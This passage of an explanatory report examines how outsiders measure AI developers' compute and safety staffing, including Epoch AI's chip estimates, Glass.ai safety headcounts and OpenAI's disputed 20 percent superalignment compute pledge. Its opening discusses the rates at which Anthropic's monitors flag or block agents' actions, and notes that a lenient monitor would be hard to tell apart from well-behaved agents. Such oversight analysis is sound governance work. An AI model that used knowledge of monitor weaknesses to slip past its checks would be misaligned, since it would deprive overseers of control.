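Human oversight is easier to express as a number of staff. According to Business Today, Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. If each case took half a day, five full-time reviewers could handle them. The online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 decisions over the month. Well-behaved agents would produce a low rate like this, but so would a lenient monitor. Outsiders could tell the difference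 only if someone tested the monitor with actions it should block.

### What prospectuses add

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must file a prospectus with audited accounts, and it is liable for material misstatements. This makes a prospectus more dependable than a blog post. But it is written for investors, who care more about contracts and costs than about how the company divides its chips between safety and capability work.

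Readers of Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 have reached very different totals even for its contracts. Kahawatungu adds up the compute contracts with seven named suppliers and gets roughly $637 billion. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, close to the $807 billion that Muppidi and Hirsch cite. Mint gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchase commitments and leases, which are mostly for computing, and mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without a fixed dollar amount, which would bring the total to as much as about $1,076 billion. These totals could all be correct, because some cover only compute while others include other commitments.

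None of these figures measures the compute that Anthropic had in 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports almost $9 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the $900.9 billion in commitments would take about 50 years to spend, although about half of it falls due by the end of 2030. Treating the commitments as current capacity would overstate that capacity many times over.

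The spending figure is closer to actual use, but it combines research with service to customers. Anthropic's spending on compute rose almost fourfold while its revenue rose 14-fold, so compute and infrastructure cost about $2 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 55 cents a year later. Anthropic may have used its chips more efficiently, charged more for its models or devoted a smaller part of its compute to research. If half of the spending was for R&D, and safety took 6 percent of that as it did in the July week, a rough estimate of the cost of safety compute is $10 million a week. The half is an assumption, and if R&D took a quarter instead, the estimate would be $5 million.

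The prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, describes one of the same leases from the supplier's side. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive access to the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Giving figures in dollars, chips and megawatts is more informative than using one unit, but the amount of computing still depends on which chips are installed. On Epoch AI's conversion, 220,000 GB200s would equal about 557,000 H100s. The power figure helps narrow this down, since newer chips draw more electricity, but only if readers know whether the 300 megawatts include cooling. A lease like this can also lead to double counting if xAI reports the data centre as capacity it owns and Anthropic reports it as capacity it uses.

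OpenAI's audited financial statement for 2025 became public without a prospectus. According to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the statement and the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This suggests that OpenAI spent heavily on compute, but the payments to Microsoft may cover other things, and OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so the accounts investors see cover far more than AI development.

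### Who checks the figures

For most of the figures above, the developer decided what to count, did the counting and chose when to publish. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like these. With access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, the evaluators could reclassify a sample of projects and check whether they also get about 6 percent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) goes further and proposes that outside auditors verify regular reports from every frontier company.

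Developers have commercial reasons to keep such information private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated before publishing the perplexity of the company's models because it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It describes the result of training, and an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The employee was writing in a personal capacity. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pre-training and is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores because most of OpenAI's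 progress in that period came from post-training.

METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

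An outsider who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have missed the acceleration. Tadepalli attributes much of it to R&D compute. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because R&D compute also includes experiments and may include the compute Anthropic uses to run Claude for its own researchers. When Claude helps a researcher finish an experiment sooner, one analyst can attribute the gain to AI and another to R&D compute. If developers reported internal inference separately, it would be easier to see how much the two explanations overlap.

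## Outside estimates of compute and staff

Where developers publish little, outside analysts rely on indirect evidence. They have plenty for estimating compute, such as electricity capacity, cloud bills, chip sales and satellite images of data centres. Their evidence about staff is mostly what employees write about themselves online, so outside counts of safety staff are much weaker than estimates of compute.

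### Whose compute Epoch AI counts

In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI. It believes these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that no Chinese developer is included yet, largely because the group's researchers know the American industry better.

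The estimates cover the compute each developer can use, regardless of who owns it. Ownership would be a poor measure for these five developers, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch counts rented chips toward the developer that rents them and subtracts them from the total of the laboratory whose parent company owns them. For example, when Anthropic began renting the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX in May 2026, about 280,000 H100-equivalents moved from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's.

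Epoch AI counts chips as "used" if they are installed and available. It doesn't model how busy they are, so a developer that runs a million H100-equivalents 60 percent of the time gets the same figure as one that runs a million 30 percent of the time, although the first does twice as much computing.

### From power and money to chips

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that the company reported for the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them for years at a time, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay for installation. The mix matters because newer chips do more computing per watt. By Epoch's figures for server power, a megawatt supports about 690 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore support between 1.3 million and 2.3 million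 H100-equivalents.

Several inputs are uncertain, including the chip mix, the rounding of the 1.9 figure and whether that figure covers only the computing equipment. Epoch gives each input a range of plausible values, repeatedly draws a random value from every range, and calculates a total for each set of draws. It reports the median of these totals, which for OpenAI is 1.74 million, and a 90 percent interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

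Epoch then checks the result against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at that year's rental prices. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch uses the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed the power figure directly and the spending method needs more assumptions.

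The main evidence for Anthropic's compute comes from OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had reasons to make a rival look smaller, Epoch gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a difference in accounting could explain the gap. Physical evidence also supports a large total, since one campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

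Google DeepMind's figure depends on dividing up its parent company's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch thinks 69 percent were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's models by companies. Epoch gives DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall:

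5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million

The two shares involve a lot of guesswork. Even the official one is ambiguous, because Google didn't say whether it was dividing electricity, dollars or computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40 percent of Google's compute. Epoch finds that hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because running DeepMind's models for consumers would take additional compute and leave little for Google's other products.

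Meta's laboratory has the same problem. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory gets about half of Meta's running chips, but considers anything from a third to 80 percent plausible and calls the range "vibe-sy". Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but that doesn't help outsiders who don't know how many people Meta counts as researchers.

SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because most of its chips were in two data centres that SpaceX has described in detail. The medians and intervals below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The method document gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000, and includes a one-in-three chance that part of a new phase was already running at the end of the year.

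| Developer | Main evidence | Median, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, guessed share | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's power estimate | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, guessed share | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
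| SpaceXAI | Known data centres | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Either OpenAI or DeepMind could have had more compute, because OpenAI's lead is 160,000 and DeepMind's interval is 1.5 million wide. The intervals also don't cover every way of defining a developer's compute. Counting the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers could raise OpenAI's median to about 2.18 million, almost the top of its interval.

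The unit also affects the measured growth rate. OpenAI's capacity grew about 9.5-fold in gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but about 17-fold in H100-equivalents, because its newer chips were more efficient.

All these figures are for 31 December 2025, and some soon went out of date. Colossus 1 and an expansion in Indiana added about 480,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, which would bring it to roughly 1.67 million, close to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI was also growing, and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

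### OpenAI's share of the world's compute

Four months before it released the data, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were still in transit or awaiting installation. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million were in operation, and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 10.6 percent of them. If they take two quarters, 12 million were in operation and OpenAI's share was 14.2 percent.

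The range of 10 to 15 percent therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about compute in the rest of the world. Including the uncertainty in OpenAI's own compute would widen it to 8 to 18 percent at the extremes. Epoch described these estimates as more tentative than its usual data, but they still support its main point that the leading laboratories did not use most of the world's AI compute. The five September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of 16 million.

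### More compute, smaller training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, but that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Both can be true because a final training run uses only a small part of a large developer's capacity. At 40 percent utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would take about half a percent of that.

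According to Epoch, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Within R&D, most of the compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

Suppose Larkfield's yearly compute grows from 400 units to 1,600:

| Larkfield (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 150 | 800 |
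| Experiments and other research | 230 | 785 |
| Final training run of the newest model | 20 | 15 |
| **All compute** | **400** | **1,600** |

The final run shrinks by a quarter while everything else grows more than fourfold. Larkfield might have good reasons for the smaller run. It may have found a way to train with less compute through its experiments, or it may get more from post-training a modest model than from pre-training a huge one. A smaller model also costs less per use, which matters a great deal to a company with around a billion users, such as OpenAI.

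An outsider who saw only Larkfield's training totals might wrongly think it was slowing down, and one who saw only its chips might wrongly expect its next model to need four times as much training compute. Epoch's data on chip use can't correct the second mistake, because it estimates each developer's total compute and doesn't divide it between models.

### The Glass.ai count of safety staff

No outside estimate of staff is as detailed as Epoch's work on compute. The best-known count comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) compared the number of safety staff at four laboratories with their total workforce. The laboratories declined to give her figures, so she used Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm whose software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

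Glass.ai found 373 people in safety roles among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. It defined safety broadly, as work on aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. It also tried to include people with uninformative job titles, such as "member of technical staff", which AI companies commonly use for researchers and engineers. The column reporting the count doesn't explain how Glass.ai decided which people with such titles worked on safety.

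The count probably missed some people, as Olson acknowledges. An engineer with a generic title and a short profile could spend every day on safety without any public sign of it. But the count could also be too high in places, because it includes fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The column says all 373 people work full time on safety, but few bounty hunters are likely to do so, and many of them are not employees. If 40 of the 373 were fellows or bounty hunters who weren't employees, the employees' share would be 3.0 percent.

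The number of safety staff Glass.ai missed matters more. If it found only half of them, the real share was 6.8 percent, and if it found a third, about 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, nine out of ten employees would be doing something else, so Olson's broader point about the balance of staff would hold despite a large undercount. Undercounting might still distort comparisons between companies, because employees of one company may describe their work online in more detail than those of another.

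### What the companies replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low and again declined to give their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team contributed to it across the company. xAI did not respond.

Anthropic's reply was the most specific. According to Mint, Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at the company, and Anthropic said this figure "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". It also said safety was embedded across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function".

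This may well be true, since a search of public profiles would easily miss people who do safety work outside a safety team. The numbers also depend heavily on which jobs count as safety work. Five months later, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more people than all the safety staff Glass.ai found there.

But nobody outside Anthropic can check the reply. "Materially" could mean 150 people or 600. Anthropic assigns its employees' work, so it could count those whose day job is reducing risks, using whatever definition it had in mind when it called 119 too low. Publishing the number and the definition would reveal little about its technology. Until Anthropic publishes them, the reply is a reason to treat 119 as a likely undercount, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

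Some companies have also declined to answer when someone else supplied the definition. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each technical safety team. It told them to count each person once, under their primary team, which makes the figure closer to a headcount. xAI reported three people in safety engineering and one in product safety. OpenAI mentioned multiple teams but gave no number, and Zhipu AI called the matter confidential.

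A year later, Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that it had "10+" people working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without giving headcounts. xAI, the only one of these companies to have given exact numbers, did not submit answers in 2026. The companies that reported small numbers gained little from it, which may be one reason larger developers prefer to list teams.

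### A count of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on AI safety worldwide, including at universities, non-profits and government institutes. The estimate is about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

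He guessed that Anthropic had 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. His list doesn't include xAI. He counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from their research output. This leaves out most security and product safety work, and anyone who does safety research only some of the time.

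| Source | Whom it counts | How | Anthropic | All laboratories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time technical safety teams | One person's estimate from public pages and research | 40 FTE | 85 FTE at three |
| Glass.ai, in Olson | Anyone found doing safety work, including fellows and bug bounty participants | Software search of online sources | 119 people | 373 people at four |
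| Anthropic's reply to Olson | People whose day job is reducing risks | Not disclosed | More than 119 | Not given |

The two counts for Anthropic differ by a factor of three. Hiring could explain some of the gap, since the company was growing fast in the months between the counts, but the higher count's wider definition probably explains more. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how many people study alignment, and the higher one for estimating how many work to reduce harm of any kind, so an average would not be a good estimate of either.

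Readers of the field analysis reported both undercounts and overcounts. One thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and the author accepted that he might be underestimating DeepMind and Anthropic. Another pointed out that he had listed one organisation twice. For groups with a wider remit, he guessed the fraction of staff who worked on AI safety, and these guesses may be too high. He put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, at 25 FTE, but a researcher there thought perhaps only a quarter of its work dealt specifically with governing the most advanced AI.

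The reader also pointed out that the author's 2022 analysis gave fewer than 50 technical safety researchers for 2016, while the 2025 version gives more than 100 for the same year. If each new edition keeps finding people whom the previous one missed, the reader argued, the real number of technical staff may be 50 to 100 percent higher than the latest estimate, or between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his method. He now assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so the 2025 version counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

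That assumption makes the growth rate less useful than the total. The analysis finds that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, but its method registers only the founding and closing of organisations. If Anthropic had gone from 10 safety researchers to 40 between 2021 and 2025, the chart would show 40 throughout. To measure growth, someone would have to repeat the count with the same rules. A second Glass.ai search could do this for the four laboratories, even if it missed the same kinds of people as the first, as long as employees had not changed how they describe their jobs.

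## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and its safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute, counted in a particular way, to one kind of safety research. Former staff later told reporters that the company hadn't kept the promise, while OpenAI said it had. Much of the disagreement is about what the promise covered.

### The wording in 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team and hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years.

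OpenAI states the pledge twice in the announcement. In the opening lines, it introduces the team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it says it will use the 20 percent over the next four years to solve superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute. A reader who saw only the opening could reasonably conclude that the team would get the compute, but OpenAI later pledges it to a research problem, whichever team works on it.

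In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview published three weeks after the announcement, Leike gave both versions in one sentence, saying the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

In the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks.

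Some press accounts made the pledge sound larger by leaving out the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post wrote in its headline that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, although the article mentioned compute that OpenAI had secured. A year later, Quartz described the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years.

### How far the readings differ

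Let C be the compute that OpenAI could use in a year when it made the pledge, and assume that its capacity triples every year. Over four years, the company then has

C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C

The pledge's literal wording can be read in at least two ways, because "compute" can mean a set of chips or an amount of computing. Suppose C is the amount of computing that all the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do in a year. If OpenAI promised a fifth of those chips for four years, the total is 0.8C, or 0.2C a year. If it promised a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, the total is 0.2C, or 0.05C a year.

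"Secured" is ambiguous too, since a company can sign contracts for chips that arrive years later. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had contracts that would triple its capacity in the second year and then hold it at that level. It had secured C + 3C + 3C + 3C = 10C over the four years, and a fifth of that is 2C. The literal wording would give the same result as the most generous reading, 20 percent of whatever OpenAI had each year, only if its contracts already covered all its later growth.

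| Reading | Share of year 1 compute | Share of year 4 compute | Four-year total | Share of all 40C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of C each year | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| 20% of C each year | 20% | 0.7% | 0.8C | 2% |
| 20% of contracted capacity (invented contracts) | 20% | 2.2% | 2C | 5% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 8C | 20% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Three of the four readings give the same share in the first year, so a safety team that received 20 percent at the start couldn't tell how much compute it would have by the end.

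The growth rate is an assumption, but it is close to outside estimates. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 imply that OpenAI's capacity grew about 3.1-fold a year in electric power and about 4.1-fold in H100-equivalents. With fourfold growth, the four-year total is 85C, and the two smallest readings fall to about 0.2 and 0.9 percent. If capacity had doubled each year, the same readings would be 1.3 and 5.3 percent.

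### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He had spoken to about six people familiar with the team's work. Their complaint doesn't depend on reading the pledge to include compute secured after that date.

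According to the sources, OpenAI gave the team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

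After resigning, Leike supported part of this account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The website OODA Loop reported a similar account from a person on the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

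None of this gives a measured share of compute. The "1% or 2% for the first three years" in Kahn's article was a source's description of a schedule that the pledge might have allowed, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The same source said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year or some variable amount.

Without a schedule, it is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024. A team receiving 4 percent of C a year would be far short of 20 percent, but only slightly short of the 5 percent that the smallest reading requires. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the last year, it could not be in breach before July 2027. Even in that last year, the team's share of capacity could be small. Under a schedule of 1, 1, 1 and 17 percent of C, the team would receive 0.17C in a year when capacity has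 reached 27C, or about 0.6 percent.

The refused requests are stronger evidence against the company, because a developer that meant to supply the compute later could have told the team when to expect it. Kahn's sources say the shortage held back the team's more ambitious research, though the team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

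### A wider promise in 2024

Two months after Kahn's report, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (US Senate, 2024). The senators left out the pledge's words "secured to date" and widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general.

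Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers by letter on 31 July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. In the letter, Kwon limited the promise to the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" and wrote that the company had always meant it to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman repeated the promise the next day but omitted the word "secured", according to the text of his post in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* (2024).

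| Date | Speaker | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI, opening lines | Compute secured to date | "This effort" | Not stated |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI, later passage | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment, in many teams | Four years |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
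| 31 July 2024 | Kwon | Computing resources OpenAI had secured (at least 20%) | Safety efforts across the company | "Multi-year" |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "The computing resources" (at least 20%) | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

The 2023 announcement reserved the compute for one problem, although OpenAI was right that not all of it was reserved for one team. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category, which includes the work on current models that OpenAI had described separately in 2023.

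The pledge is much easier to keep if it covers more kinds of safety work. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, had secured 100 units of compute when it made the same pledge. Its superalignment team uses 2 units, and other teams use 1 unit on the same problem. Safety training and testing for current models take 8 units, and classifiers that detect misuse take 9. Larkfield has then devoted 2 percent of that compute to the team, 3 percent to superintelligence alignment and 20 percent to safety across the company. If it was already using the 17 units for current models before the pledge, it could meet the company-wide version by adding only 3 units.

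The senators had also asked what percentage OpenAI was devoting to safety research, but only if it did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI said it was honouring the pledge, so it didn't have to answer. It probably had much of the necessary information, since a company that sets compute budgets every quarter has some record of what each team received. Its more recent figure of roughly 20 percent is for monitoring overhead, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

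### The people who left in 2024

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit the company in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By his count, only about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, individual decisions by people who were "giving up".

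Kokotajlo put his name to the figures, which makes them easier to weigh than those of an anonymous source. Outsiders can also check some of them, because Goldman names Sutskever, Leike and eight others who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Those are ten of the roughly 14 departures, if Kokotajlo's 30 included the two team leaders. But Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he must have learned of the later departures from other people or from public announcements.

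His figures follow one group of people over time and don't measure the size of a team. If OpenAI hired 10 new AGI safety researchers while 14 of the original 30 left, it had 26 in August, a fall of 13 percent, even though it had lost nearly half of the original group and their experience.

The number also leaves out the people who, Goldman notes, worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. Kokotajlo said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but it isn't clear whether his 16 includes all of them. The 2025 field analysis gives almost the same number for OpenAI, 15 FTE, but it uses a different definition, so the match may be a coincidence.

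In its reply, which Goldman added the next day, OpenAI gave no count. The company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Goldman reports no objection from OpenAI to the 30, the 16 or the definition of AGI safety. That is a reason to take the estimate seriously, though companies often avoid discussing individual departures.

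### The Preparedness dispute

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the change as part of a restructuring and reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

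OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the publication that ran *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The first publication added the denial to the top of its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

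As Constantin points out, both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, stayed. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he will concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves, one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement.

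The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "team", which could include three specialists who report to the same executive or only a group with its own manager, budget and meetings. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's statement suggests that Jain has one, although an executive with many other duties may have less time to compare risks than a dedicated manager. To judge whether the reorganisation weakened the work, outsiders would need to know who did risk assessments in June and who did them in August, how much time they spent on them, and who could delay a release.

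Adnkronos calls Preparedness the third safety unit to disappear in two years, and doubts that this is an organisational coincidence. The count depends on the exact period and on what qualifies as a safety team. The same article lists three earlier closures, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which makes four with Preparedness, although Superalignment closed slightly more than two years before Preparedness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as a group of seven that promoted OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Someone who counts only teams that test models or do technical research might leave it out.

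### A team's name and its capacity

Suppose Larkfield has a safety team of 40 full-time people. It could dissolve the team and move everyone into product groups, where 35 of them still spend four days a week on the same safety work. Or it could keep the team but assign 24 members to product launches for half their time. Safety work gets 28 full-time equivalents (FTE) in both cases (35 × 0.8, or 16 + 24 × 0.5), but the safety team has zero members in the first case and 40 in the second.

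The Superalignment team seems to have lost capacity well before OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after November 2023, although he formally remained at OpenAI until the following May. They also thought he was the only member with enough influence to persuade OpenAI to provide the compute. A staff list from early 2024 might have shown two leaders and about 25 researchers, but not that the team lacked compute or that one of its leaders was no longer involved.

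Creating a team can make safety staffing appear to grow more than it did. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Counting every member as a new safety researcher would therefore have overstated the increase, although the team also took in people from elsewhere in the company and was advertising for more.

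A developer can also have good reasons to dissolve a safety team. After Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI said it had folded the superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to this change, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find problems earlier and have more influence on its design, but a manager facing a launch deadline may give them other work.

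The kind of safety work can also change. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical methods for controlling future ones. If OpenAI had moved all 25 researchers to such testing, its safety headcount would have stayed the same, but 25 fewer people would have been working on the problem the pledge was meant to address.

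When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it transferred all seven employees, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". By August 2026, both Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had left the company. The reports don't say that the reorganisations caused either departure. Still, a count on the day of a transfer would miss anyone who leaves in the following months. Nobody appeared to lose a job when Preparedness changed, but that is only early evidence of how the change affected staffing.

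### How much the reports can prove

Most of the evidence about the pledge comes from Kahn's unnamed sources. They had good reason to stay anonymous, since under OpenAI's separation agreements at the time, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. They were also close enough to know which requests managers had refused. But people familiar with the Superalignment team may not have seen what other safety teams received, which matters if the pledge covered the whole company. The six sources are therefore more reliable on the Superalignment team's shortage of chips than on OpenAI's total spending on safety.

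No internal records have settled either dispute. For the pledge, budgets would show how much compute the Superalignment team received, and project records could show how much superintelligence research other teams did.

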